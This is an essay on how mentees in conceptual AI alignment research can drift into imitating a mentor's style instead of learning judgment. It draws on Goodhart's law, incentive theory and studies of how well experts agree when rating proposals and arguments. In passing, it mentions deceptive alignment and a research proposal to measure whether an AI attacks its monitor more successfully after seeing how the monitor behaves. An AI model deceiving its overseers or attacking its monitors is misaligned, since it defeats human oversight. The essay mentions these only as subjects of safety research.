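# Imitating the mentor's style instead of learning judgment in conceptual AI alignment research

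## What is a mentee in conceptual alignment research meant to learn, and who gives the feedback?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Much of the research relies on argument rather than experiment, on questions such as what an "agent" is or whether a safety scheme would still hold in a system far more capable than any that exists. Newcomers often learn this work from a mentor, and because experiments seldom settle such questions, they judge their progress mostly by the mentor's reactions. From those reactions a mentee could learn to judge arguments, but could also learn what the mentor likes to hear.

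One forum author has described how quickly the second kind of learning can start. While the author was helping a mentor work out how to approach a problem, the mentor said aloud whenever a remark was useful. This disrupted the conversation, so they agreed that she would snap her fingers instead. The author immediately noticed a shift from trying to solve the problem and say true things to trying to earn snaps. This is one person's introspection, and the author doesn't say whether the problem concerned alignment. Still, the shift happened under favorable conditions, with the mentor in the room and snapping only at remarks she found helpful.

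### Questions the world does not answer

Conceptual research is work on questions with no accessible ground truth and no agreed method of settling them, where progress comes from weighing arguments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, defines it by how people can check it rather than by how difficult the thinking is. Some research can be checked by whether a number goes up, and what he calls normal science can be checked with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, people think, argue and come to a view, with no answer afterwards to check it against. Carlsmith leaves out Einstein's relativity, although it was an enormous conceptual advance, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. He includes philosophy, and also forecasting the far future, where the true answer arrives too late to be useful. From alignment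 he includes attempts to formalise agency, work to clarify threats, and criticism of safety proposals that nobody can yet test.

For example, Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, asked what it means for a system to reason about the real world. He was writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the theory of alignment. The question matters because some alignment difficulties seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world. The Go program AlphaGo reasons only about a Go board, which is one reason not to fear that it will take over the world. Reasoning about the real world can't require that the possibilities a system considers literally include reality as it is, because ancient humans reasoned perfectly well in general without any notion that physical equations describe the universe. If it instead means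 building internal models of the whole of reality, someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's muddled thoughts about a forest full of spirits count as such a model and a chessboard doesn't. Soares had no answer and suspected that the questions themselves were confused.

Deconfusion is MIRI's word for making a muddled question clear enough that people can reason about it without contradicting themselves. Abram Demski (2021), in *Deconfusion*, notes that the word names a branch of alignment research in the narrow sense and applies to any subject in the broad one. Soares uses infinity as an example. At ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were more or less as puzzled as he was. At twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Deconfusion can therefore pass from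 one person to another, which is the best reason for having a mentor.

A mentee who offers a third definition of "reasoning about the real world" cannot run an experiment to find out whether it is any good. MIRI acknowledged the same problem with its own results, which people had to judge mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Some questions do become testable in time, but that is little help to a mentee deciding this month which idea to drop. Carlsmith mentions deceptive alignment, the worry that an AI might behave well in order to hide other aims, which researchers once discussed in theory and have since begun to study in actual models.

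A mentee also can't simply go by what the experts think, because they disagree about the basics. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Buck Shlegeris asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half of the "experts" will consider their research direction misguided. If that is even roughly right, how a mentee's work is judged depends a good deal on who the mentor is. But Carlsmith thinks people in analytic philosophy agree reasonably well about what counts as a good argument or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the conclusions. An expert's reaction to a mentee's argument may therefore be more useful than the same expert's reaction to its conclusion.

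The mentee is meant to learn what is usually called research taste, the ability to judge which problems, ideas and arguments are worth pursuing. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses the term to mean roughly the choice of good problems. Neel Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, uses it more broadly, for the intuitions and judgments behind every open-ended decision in a project, including which anomaly to chase and which explanation to distrust. Nanda insists that taste is mostly learned and not mystical. Independent judgment, the part of taste that matters especially for conceptual work, is the ability to assess an idea on its merits, including where the mentor has given no view or is wrong.

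### Feedback from mentors and exercises

Olah notes that testing a research idea properly often takes months, so researchers can test their taste only a few times a year. In his Exercise 1, a researcher gets feedback faster by writing down a list of research ideas and having a mentor they respect rate each from 1 to 10. After some reflection, the two discuss the ideas they disagree on. Olah treats the ratings as a proxy for real tests. He acknowledges that each rating is worth less than a real test, but a researcher can get many more of them. If an idea takes four months to try, a researcher finds out whether three ideas work each year, while a mentor might rate thirty in an afternoon.

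The discussion at the end seems to me to be the half of the exercise that matters most.

A score of 7 or 3 gives the mentor's verdict without the reasons, so a mentee who collects only scores can't tell a flaw in the idea from a quirk of the mentor. Olah describes the exercise in what he calls a rough note, and he believes that such exercises improved his own taste and helped the occasional person he mentored. Christian Szegedy, one of the researchers who sent him suggestions, wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since the people who ignored their mentors and failed are not around to give advice.

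Nanda makes the same case by comparing doing research oneself to reinforcement learning, where the reward comes long after the action, and learning from a mentor to training on examples labelled with the right answer. To learn more from each of the mentor's answers, Nanda advises mentees to predict the answer and the reasoning behind it before they ask. When the prediction is wrong, they should work out what the mentor knew or noticed that they did not. He also recommends repeating the mentor's argument in their own words and asking what is missing.

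This advice is sensible, but it applies only in part to conceptual work. Nanda opened the series with *How I Think About My Research Process*, which he addressed to people who study the inner workings of neural networks and, more broadly, to people in "any empirical science with short feedback loops". In such a field the mentor's label is provisional, because someone runs the experiment and the result sometimes shows that the mentor was wrong. Without the experiment, a mentee who predicts the mentor correctly nine times in ten has learned a lot about the mentor. Whether they have learned as much about the subject depends on how often the mentor is right, and on whether they predicted the answer by working through the problem or by knowing the mentor.

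Exercises look more impersonal, but their answers can still depend on an expert's judgment. *Content and takeaways from SERI MATS training program* describes how participants at SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with alignment researchers, practised turning an intuitive concept into a formal mathematical object. The forum post *Alignment research exercises* lists dozens of problems, some with linked answers. One asks readers to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which an AI learns a person's goals by working alongside that person, does not solve the alignment problem. The question states the conclusion, so readers only have to supply the reasons. One commenter looked up the answer provided, could not see how it showed that such an AI would be dangerous, and wrote a different one. Two answers to a textbook physics problem could be checked against a measurement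 or a proof, but the commenter had nothing independent to check these against. Another commenter wanted to protect "fragile baby ontologies", new ways of dividing up the subject, from established terms such as "reward" and "objective" that everyone took for granted. This person found that working on the concepts alone was slow and gave almost no feedback.

Sometimes the person who sets the exercise is also the mentor the mentee hopes to get. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* describes a set of problems Hebbar wrote in 2022 that doubled as the application to work with him and Soares. MIRI planned prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers. In one problem, applicants had a computer of unlimited speed and memory and had to design an AI that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, writing down every difficulty they noticed. In another, they applied arguments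 from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect doom to an alignment proposal, and said whether each argument was valid and what loopholes it had. Hebbar was asking for disagreement, but applicants had some reason to wonder which disagreements would be well received, because Soares had written four years earlier that MIRI used to require an extremely close fit on research taste from the people it hired and was only then relaxing the requirement somewhat.

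A rubric can make the judging more explicit. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts, on subjects including decision theory and AI risk. Experts rated the arguments by detailed written criteria. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an earlier account of the project, lists seven scores for each critique, including its correctness, its clarity, how central a point it attacks and how much dead weight it carries. The team's premise is that experts can judge an argument more easily than the truth of its conclusion. The team built the collection to test AI models and doesn't report using it on mentees, but it would be easy to adapt. A mentee could rate an argument and then look at the expert's rating. A perfect score, for a model or a mentee, means matching the experts'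 ratings exactly, and doesn't show how well those ratings track good conceptual work.

In all of these arrangements, a mentor's criticism is probably easier to check than a mentor's praise. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* made this point about AI reviewers. When a reviewer names something missing from an analysis, the commenter can usually check, but when the reviewer says the analysis looks good, the commenter can't verify that nothing is missing. The same should hold for human reviewers, because a mentee can examine an objection but has nothing to examine when the mentor just snaps their fingers in approval.

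### When approval becomes the aim

The forum author called what happened with the snaps "Goodharting". Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants, tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for the proxy. DYEL's *Goodhart's law* traces the idea to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed it in monetary policy, and gives the familiar example of school test scores, which stop tracking learning once teachers teach to the test. Alignment researchers worry about the same thing in AI systems. The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* stresses that a system trained on a flawed proxy will look fine at first, and that the serious trouble comes with optimisation pressure.

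A mentee is meant to learn judgment, but the feedback is a proxy for it, either the mentor's approval or an exercise score. At first the two may go together quite well, because a competent mentor tends to like good ideas. As the mentee adjusts to the feedback, they can earn approval by learning to spot the hole in an argument before the mentor does, but also by using the mentor's favourite terms or praising the problems the mentor praises. Such praise is a taste signal, an outward mark of good taste that a person can display without having any. The mentor may respond the same way in both cases. The failure is that a mentee working for approval or a score ends up with style imitation instead of independent judgment, reproducing the mentor's vocabulary, framings and stated preferences without the reasoning behind them.

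Yudkowsky's *Guessing the Teacher's Password* gives the classic description. A teacher asks a pupil to explain why a metal plate beside a radiator is warmer on its far side than on its near side. The pupil remembers that the teacher has lately been saying "heat conduction" and "heat convection", and offers one of them. The phrase doesn't lead the pupil to expect anything in particular about the plate, and conduction in fact gives no reason to expect the far side to be warmer. Similarly, a child can say that light is made of waves, just as a physicist does, without knowing what the words mean. One reader objected that the pupil's guess is a good hypothesis about the teacher. That seems right, and it makes the problem worse, because the pupil may be reasoning well and steadily improving at predicting the teacher instead of learning about heat.

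A mentee who says that a proposal "only works if the system isn't reasoning about the real world" can't check the claim physically, as Yudkowsky's pupil could by touching the plate. A mentor who hears a familiar phrase used in the right place may well assume that the mentee understands it.

Agreement with a mentor doesn't by itself show whether a mentee has learned judgment or is imitating. A student who accepts Cantor's account of infinity can agree with his teachers completely because he follows the reasoning, can extend it to a case they never discussed, and can catch a lecturer's slip. Similarly, a mentee who has understood a mentor's view will often sound exactly like the mentor. Deliberate deference also differs from imitation. Someone three weeks into a subject may reasonably think, "my mentor expects this approach to fail, I can't yet see why, and I'll go with that for now." This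 person knows which beliefs rest on trust and can revisit them later, whereas an imitator has lost track of which beliefs those are and mistakes the mentor's conclusion for their own.

None of this requires an intent to deceive. At nine, Yudkowsky was proud of knowing that light was waves. Years later, after spending three days on the wave equation, he realised he had never known what physicists meant by "waves". He thinks this happens by default unless someone trains a person out of it. The author in the finger-snap story wanted to help, and noticed the drift only by paying attention to it.

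Olah warns about a related but more deliberate problem. He sometimes talks to PhD students whose interests differ from their advisor's and who try to contort those interests into something the advisor will find "palatable". He thinks the resulting ideas are optimised for compromise rather than quality, and that the students lose the chance to develop their own taste. He adds that this can happen even when the people around a student nominally support any direction, because it is hard to keep going when nobody else is enthusiastic. He doesn't say how many students he has seen do this, and he is discussing PhD students in general rather than those in alignment. He suggests either moving to a group that shares one's interests, or buying into the current group's interests for a while and trying to exercise good taste within them.

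## How can seeking approval teach imitation instead of judgment?

A mentee can drift into imitation simply because it earns more approval per hour than thinking does. An invented example shows how. Suppose a mentor's approval of a piece of work depends on the quality of the reasoning, on how closely the work resembles the mentor's own style, and on noise such as the mentor's mood that day:

approval = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × style + noise

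This mentor's approval gives quality a weight of 0.7 and style a weight of 0.3, though the mentor may not realise that style counts at all. An hour of working through arguments raises the mentee's quality by 0.1, which adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to approval. An hour of reading the mentor's old posts raises style by 0.3, because phrases are easier to pick up than judgment, and this adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A mentee who has limited hours and wants approval will therefore spend the next hour on style.

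With weights of 0.85 on quality and 0.15 on style, the same two hours add 0.085 to the mentor's approval if spent on reasoning and 0.045 if spent on style, so the mentee goes back to reasoning. Because an hour improves style three times as much as quality here, the mentee favors reasoning only if the mentor values quality more than three times as much as style, which means a weight above 0.75. A mentor who truthfully says "I mostly care about the reasoning" may still be teaching style if their weight on quality is below that.

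The mentor will also get a misleading picture of who is improving. Over ten hours at the original weights, a mentee who works only on style gains 0.9 in approval and nothing in quality, while one who works only on reasoning gains 0.7 in approval and 1.0 in quality. Repeating whatever got a warm response last time is enough to lead a mentee toward style, even if nobody calculates these returns.

In practice, each extra hour spent studying the mentor's style would add less resemblance, since a mentor has a limited number of favourite phrases. Once an hour adds less than about 0.23, working on reasoning earns more approval and the mentee switches to it. A long apprenticeship might therefore recover from a start spent on imitation, but a short one might end before the switch.

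### Rewarding effort that the mentor can't see

Economists have studied this problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides one pool of effort among several tasks. One of their examples was paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills on the test. In the model, a worker does both tasks only if the last hour spent on each earns the same. If nobody can measure creative thinking, an hour spent teaching it earns nothing, so teachers will keep teaching it only if the employer pays nothing extra for basic skills either.

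They prove a version of this for a building contractor. The homeowner can measure some of the contractor's work, such as finishing on time, but not attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a share that depends on measured performance, the best one pays only the fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without extra pay.

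The equivalent mentor would offer a secure place and the same encouragement however the work turns out. A mentee curious about the questions would then have no reason to chase approval. But a bonus in this model only motivates, while a mentor's reactions also carry information, so a mentor who stopped reacting would stop teaching. I think the result better supports separating a mentor's reactions from decisions about jobs and places than withholding the reactions.

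*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows that a better scoring rule can sometimes help. In its classroom example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can study, which raises both, or can cheat on the test or copy the homework. If an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one score, while an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, dishonesty is the quickest way to raise either score alone. But to match an hour of studying on both scores, the student needs 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. The teacher can therefore weight the two scores so that the student spends all their time studying.

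Their general theorem is that an evaluator can induce effort on an activity exactly when no mix of other activities would do at least as well on every score the evaluator sees with less total effort. If any rule that rewards higher scores can induce that effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too. The theorem assumes that the student plans perfectly with a fixed amount of effort, and that the evaluator knows how much each activity adds to each score.

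Leaving noise aside, the invented mentor forms one overall impression of the work, and about 47 minutes spent on style raises it as much as an hour spent on reasoning. By the theorem, any reward that rises with that impression favours style, so bigger prizes or warmer praise for the best work can't fix the problem.

Asking for a second piece of work could make reasoning more rewarding than imitation. Suppose the mentor also asks for a spoken critique of an unfamiliar paper, and an hour of reasoning raises the mentor's impression of each piece by 0.07. An hour spent learning which problems the mentor likes adds 0.09 to the written work and nothing to the critique, while an hour spent learning how the mentor phrases objections adds 0.09 to the critique and nothing to the written work. If the two pieces count equally, an hour of reasoning raises the mentor's average impression by 0.07, and an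 hour of imitation raises it by 0.045. This works only if each piece requires a different kind of imitation, because the advantage disappears if the same phrases impress the mentor in both.

Mentors don't know these numbers, and mentees have to guess what their mentors reward. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who may not fully understand the scoring rule, and who want a reasonably high chance of passing rather than the highest possible score. That sounds more like someone applying to work with a mentor, who has to meet a standard without being sure what it is.

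### When picking up the style is a way of learning

Imitating a mentor's style can still teach the mentee something. Someone who copies the mentor's habit of asking "what is this a proxy for?" may start to notice proxies.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming a rule from improving by what a person's response to the rule causes. A person games the rule when their response changes its verdict but not the quality it is meant to detect, and improves when the quality itself rises. For example, a software company might favour applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more to get the job will improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but not if good engineers merely tend to contribute more. A company that looks only at past applicants would see the same correlation between contributing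 and skill in both cases.

A mentor who notices that strong researchers share a vocabulary is in the same position as the company. Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing rules that produce improvement could also be used to work out which variables in a system cause which, given only a map of which ones are directly linked. Correlational data can't generally settle that. The proof assumes that people respond roughly optimally to the rule, and that wherever one thing causes another, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are still possible, but that designing them without some causal reasoning is unlikely to succeed.

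They also show that rewarding a symptom of skill can work when changing the symptom and its cause together is easier than changing the symptom alone. This might be true of a mentor's concepts if it is easier to use them correctly by understanding them than by memorising where they go.

Suppose that in the invented example, an hour spent on style also raises quality by 0.03. That hour now earns 0.111 in approval, so the mentee prefers it even more strongly. By the definition Miller and colleagues use, the mentor's feedback produces improvement because quality goes up. But the mentee gains less than a third of what they would have gained from an hour spent on reasoning. The harm from imitation may therefore be mostly the better learning it displaces, which is harder to notice than a mentee who learns nothing.

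A mentor also can't permanently classify features of the work as real or superficial. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that the same visible change can come from a cause that matters or from one that doesn't. A mentee whose drafts start to include a careful list of assumptions may have begun to examine assumptions, or may have noticed that the mentor's drafts include such a list.

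### When nobody will find out who was right

A mentor's approval may depend on style even if the mentor isn't vain. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion even when the supervisor isn't vain, because the firm needs to get effort out of workers whose performance it can judge only subjectively.

The blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss wants to know a number, such as the best value for a design parameter. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can work to produce a better one. If no other evidence about the number will ever appear, the boss can reward effort only by checking how close the employee's estimate comes to the boss's. Suppose the right value is 50 and the boss thinks it is 60. An employee who works hard and reports 52 looks worse than one who finds out what the boss thinks and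 reports 60.

Conceptual research is close to this situation. A mentor who wants only the truth still has to compare a mentee's conclusion with something, usually their own view. The mentor then treats agreement as evidence of good work, and gives weight to style because they don't know the right answer. The parallel is weaker when the mentor can follow the mentee's argument step by step, because the boss in the model sees only a number.

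A boss in this model should hide their opinion until the employee has done the work. *Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, and suggests this is because their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. Monitoring supervisors directly may not help, since Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, count the creation of yes-men among its problems. Alignment mentors have a simpler difficulty, since many have already published their opinions.

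One commenter on the post doubted that yes-men were common, because disagreeing with management was more fashionable where they had worked. Alignment may well be more like those workplaces than like the firm in the model. But the problem would remain, because a mentor who enjoys disagreement can reward a certain manner of disagreeing, which a mentee can learn to imitate.

Conformity can also affect which ideas a mentor hears. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more about a set of projects than the person choosing among them. The two want the same thing, except that the adviser doesn't consider what the other person would gain by rejecting every project. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards projects that look better, even if another would be better for both people. A mentee who expects the mentor to ask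 "why not just carry on with my project?" has a similar reason to pitch the idea that is easiest to like. Olah's students with their "palatable" ideas had different interests from their advisors, but in this model the distortion appears even when interests nearly coincide.

### Four ways for approval to stop tracking judgment

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can make it stop tracking the goal. Their examples include wind speeds and school tests. The mentoring examples here are invented.

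Regressional failure happens even when nobody games the ratings, because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. If a mentee has thirty ideas rated and pursues the top one, that idea probably owes part of its rating to the mentor misreading it or being in a good mood. If worth and noise are normally distributed and vary by the same amount, an idea rated four points above average is typically only two points better than average. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post that introduced the four categories, calls this kind the most benign and the hardest to avoid. The mentee should still choose the top idea, but should expect it to be worse than its rating suggests.

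Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person on record needed leg braces to walk. Among ordinary mentees, those who agree more with a competent mentor probably have better judgment. A mentee who agrees with the mentor about all thirty ideas is outside that range. Two people who think for themselves about hard questions will sometimes disagree, so perfect agreement is more likely to come from copying. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the behaviour changes sharply.

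How much harm seeking approval does may depend on how large the mentor's errors are and how often they occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it depends on how often the gap between the two is very large. Harm is more likely when the gap is occasionally enormous. If this carries over to mentoring, a mentor who is slightly wrong about most things is safer to please than one who is usually right but wildly overrates one idea. A mentee who tries hard enough to please the second mentor will end up working on that idea.

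Causal failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the students' grades. A conscientious mentor can do something similar by rewriting a mentee's muddled paragraph clearly and then, a week later, finding the draft much improved. The draft is better, but the mentor's opinion of it is now weak evidence about the mentee.

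Adversarial failure involves another person with their own aims. An applicant who wants a place with a mentor might search the mentor's old comments for objections the mentor has praised and raise them in the application. Manheim and Garrabrant include what they call cobra effects in this category. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The invented mentee who spends the next hour on style also belongs in this category, because the prospect of approval changes the mentee's aim.

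The adversarial category may be too wide, as *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues. In mentoring, it groups the calculating applicant with the sincere person who found themselves working for finger snaps, though a mentor would want to treat them differently. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the proxy secret from people who might game it. But Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that decisions reveal information about the rule, and that secrecy favours insiders. Mentees who already know the mentor's friends would be the first to work out what the mentor likes.

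### The most a perfect copy can achieve

Suppose a mentee ignores style and learns to predict the mentor's ratings of ideas perfectly. If those ratings correlate 0.5 with the ideas' true worth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, then the mentee's predictions also correlate 0.5 with true worth, because they are the same numbers. More practice at predicting the ratings can't raise that correlation, because the only errors left are the mentor's.

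A mentee can get past this limit on copying by being right where the mentor is wrong, but they would lose points for it in an exercise scored by agreement. Someone who could see the true worth of every idea would correlate only 0.5 with this mentor, while a perfect copy would correlate 1 and rank first.

High but imperfect agreement with a mentor also reveals little about a mentee's judgment. If the mentor's ratings correlate 0.5 with true worth and the mentee's correlate 0.9 with the mentor's, the mentee's correlation with true worth could be anywhere between about 0.07 and 0.83, depending on whether the remaining disagreements tend to correct the mentor's mistakes or add new ones. If the disagreements are unrelated to true worth, the mentee's correlation is 0.45, slightly worse than the mentor's.

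The figure of 0.5 is a strict ceiling only for a mentee who also copies the random variation in the mentor's ratings. If the mentor rates the same ideas twice, some months apart, and the two sets of ratings correlate 0.64, then part of each rating is noise. A mentee who learned only the stable part of the mentor's opinion would reach a correlation of 0.5 divided by the square root of 0.64, or about 0.63, and would judge ideas better than the mentor does on any single day. The mentee would still repeat the mentor's consistent errors. Averaging the ratings of several mentors would remove some of these errors, but not the ones the mentors share.

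Beginners may still gain a lot from copying, since a mentee whose own ratings correlate 0.1 with true worth does much better by using a mentor's ratings that correlate 0.5. But mentees can't tell from the agreement score when to stop copying.

### Wouldn't a good mentor see through style?

An obvious objection is that experienced researchers aren't fooled by their own jargon. In the model, this means a lower weight on style. If a mentor saw through style completely, the weight would be zero, and the hour of imitation would gain the mentee nothing. But with the hourly gains in the example, any weight below 0.25 is low enough for the mentee to return to reasoning.

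Harder problems require a more discerning mentor. On a hard conceptual question, an hour of honest thought might raise quality by 0.02 instead of 0.1, and the weight on style would then have to fall below about 0.06. So the mentor needs to be most discerning on the questions where thinking is slowest to show results, but those are also the questions where a mentor is most likely to judge the work by whether it sounds right.

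If a mentor ignores vocabulary but responds to subtler resemblances, such as a favourite way of framing a problem, the weight on style stays at 0.3 but style takes longer to learn. If an hour raises style by 0.15 instead of 0.3, that hour earns 0.045 in approval, and reasoning is again the better use of the time. This may be the more realistic defence, since a mentor needn't be immune to flattery if the only flattery that works is hard to produce.

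Mentees also care about things other than approval, which can easily change the result of the example. The two hours differed by only 0.02 points of approval. If the mentee values each point of quality for its own sake at more than 0.2 points of approval, the next hour goes to reasoning. Many people who choose to work on alignment presumably value quality at least that much. But when a job depends on the mentor's opinion and approval counts double, the mentee has to value quality twice as much to make the same choice.

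None of this raises the limit on what a mentee can learn by copying, because a mentor who isn't swayed by style can still misjudge quality. A mentee seeking that mentor's approval would then have good reason to work hard at reasoning as the mentor understands it, including the mentor's misunderstandings.

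## How well do experts' ratings track good conceptual work?

Nobody can check experts' ratings of conceptual work against right answers, but researchers can measure whether experts agree with one another. Two recent AI safety projects have done so. In one, safety researchers judging research proposals agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. In the other, a small group of colleagues judging philosophical arguments agreed fairly well. The second result is encouraging for a mentee who wants to learn from an expert's reaction to an argument, provided the colleagues don't all make the same mistakes.

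### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected human grades for AI safety research proposals so that they could test AI models' judgments against them. The graders were ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in empirical AI safety. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. The researchers were asked to grade like mentors choosing projects for new research fellows, which is close to what happens when a mentee brings a mentor a list of ideas. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and a 5 meant an idea at the level of a full-time safety researcher.

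Four researchers independently rated each set of proposals, spending about six minutes on each proposal. They then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The two pairs didn't talk to each other, so each could serve as held-out raters for the other, meaning experts whose ratings are used to test ratings they had no part in forming.

Before any discussion, held-out raters agreed with a researcher's preference between two proposals 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If every comparison has a right answer, and the raters are equally accurate and make independent errors, 53% agreement would mean that each rater is right about 62% of the time. A mentee who dropped one idea for another because of one such judgment would then choose wrongly nearly four times in ten.

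Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement afterwards was 49%. Counting only judgments that researchers made with strong confidence raised the pre-discussion figure to 59%. After discussion, agreement on strong-confidence judgments reached 68%, the only result clearly better than chance. That figure comes from about 60 comparisons, fewer than a fifth of the total, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low.

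For the finished benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and held-out raters agreed with the confident researcher on 77% of those they could compare. The figure could have been from 70% to 82%, depending on which surplus pairs the team dropped. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs and another for 27. The 77% therefore measures how often experts agree with a confident colleague about a large difference in quality. Agreement would probably be closer to the original 53% when a mentee asks a mentor to choose between two decent ideas.

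The team recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different empirical expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5%, it was unclear how far the proposals answered the question. The remaining 19% had other causes.

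About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or gaps in knowledge, which a mentor can fix by rereading or asking. Another 44% came from different expectations or priorities, which are harder to resolve. In one discussion, a researcher liked a proposal to check whether attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules leave detectable traces, because it was the simplest first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings. Her mentee might learn to look for simple first steps and his might learn to look for new ideas, and each could believe that this preference was simply good taste.

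The low agreement may understate experts' ability to judge proposals. An AI system had already filtered the proposals several times for quality, and nearly three quarters of the scores were a 2 or a 3. Experts would probably agree more about a beginner's list that included a few obviously bad ideas. Some of the ten experts were also rating work outside their specialities.

But the researchers had similar trouble in a side experiment comparing AI-written proposals with paraphrased proposals by human researchers. They preferred each kind about half the time and agreed with one another only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise. In an earlier informal trial, the team had slipped two AI-written proposals into a real selection round, and nobody noticed. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last.

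All of this concerns empirical research. One proposal was to build a monitor for an AI and measure whether the AI attacks the monitor more successfully after seeing how it behaves. Two people could do that in a few months and learn something from the result. None of the researchers had to judge a definition of agency or an argument about the far future, so the study is only indirect evidence about conceptual work. It might understate how well experts judge such work, since they can judge whether an argument is valid without agreeing about how a technique will generalise. But it might overstate their judgment, since a mentor who works on conceptual questions has had fewer experimental results to learn from.

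### Rating arguments instead of proposals

More direct evidence comes from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), the collection of rated arguments behind the Conceptual Reasoning Index. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) described a version with 951 critiques of position texts. Cooper and colleagues described a larger version, with 1,461 arguments, in August 2026, by which time they had made 2,140 ratings. The detailed figures on rater agreement come from the smaller version.

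Of the seven scores, which all run from 0 to 1, the product of centrality and strength matters most. Centrality measures how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes. For example, if both scores are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and someone who had fully believed the position should now be about 75% confident in it. The overall score starts from this product and goes up or down for things like insight, clarity and errors. Under the rubric, saying that most philosophers disagree with a position earns a strength score of 0.

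One text in the collection is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. In one critique, the objection is that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes. Another critique starts with the same sentence but places the hidden "ought" in the claim that all her beliefs are true, since that implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. They separated the two critiques almost perfectly, though a reader going by vocabulary would have trouble telling them apart. The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave the bad one 0.9.

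Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and was the only rater for most of them, so the team checked how close other people came to her ratings. They used a loss that is roughly the average gap between two people's scores, with half the weight on the overall score. Caspar Oesterheld's ratings had a loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings on the 209 critiques they both rated. Chi Nguyen's loss was 0.151 on 103 critiques, and Alexander Kastner's was 0.159 on 127. GPT-5, the best model they tested at the time, had losses between 0.204 and 0.211 on the same three sets.

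The team also had four people rate the same 52 critiques, with two more rating some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing the results, under instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Each rater's loss against the eventual group average fell from between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion to between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters came to agree closely about the strength of one critique although they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. This fits Carlsmith's impression that philosophers agree more about arguments than about conclusions.

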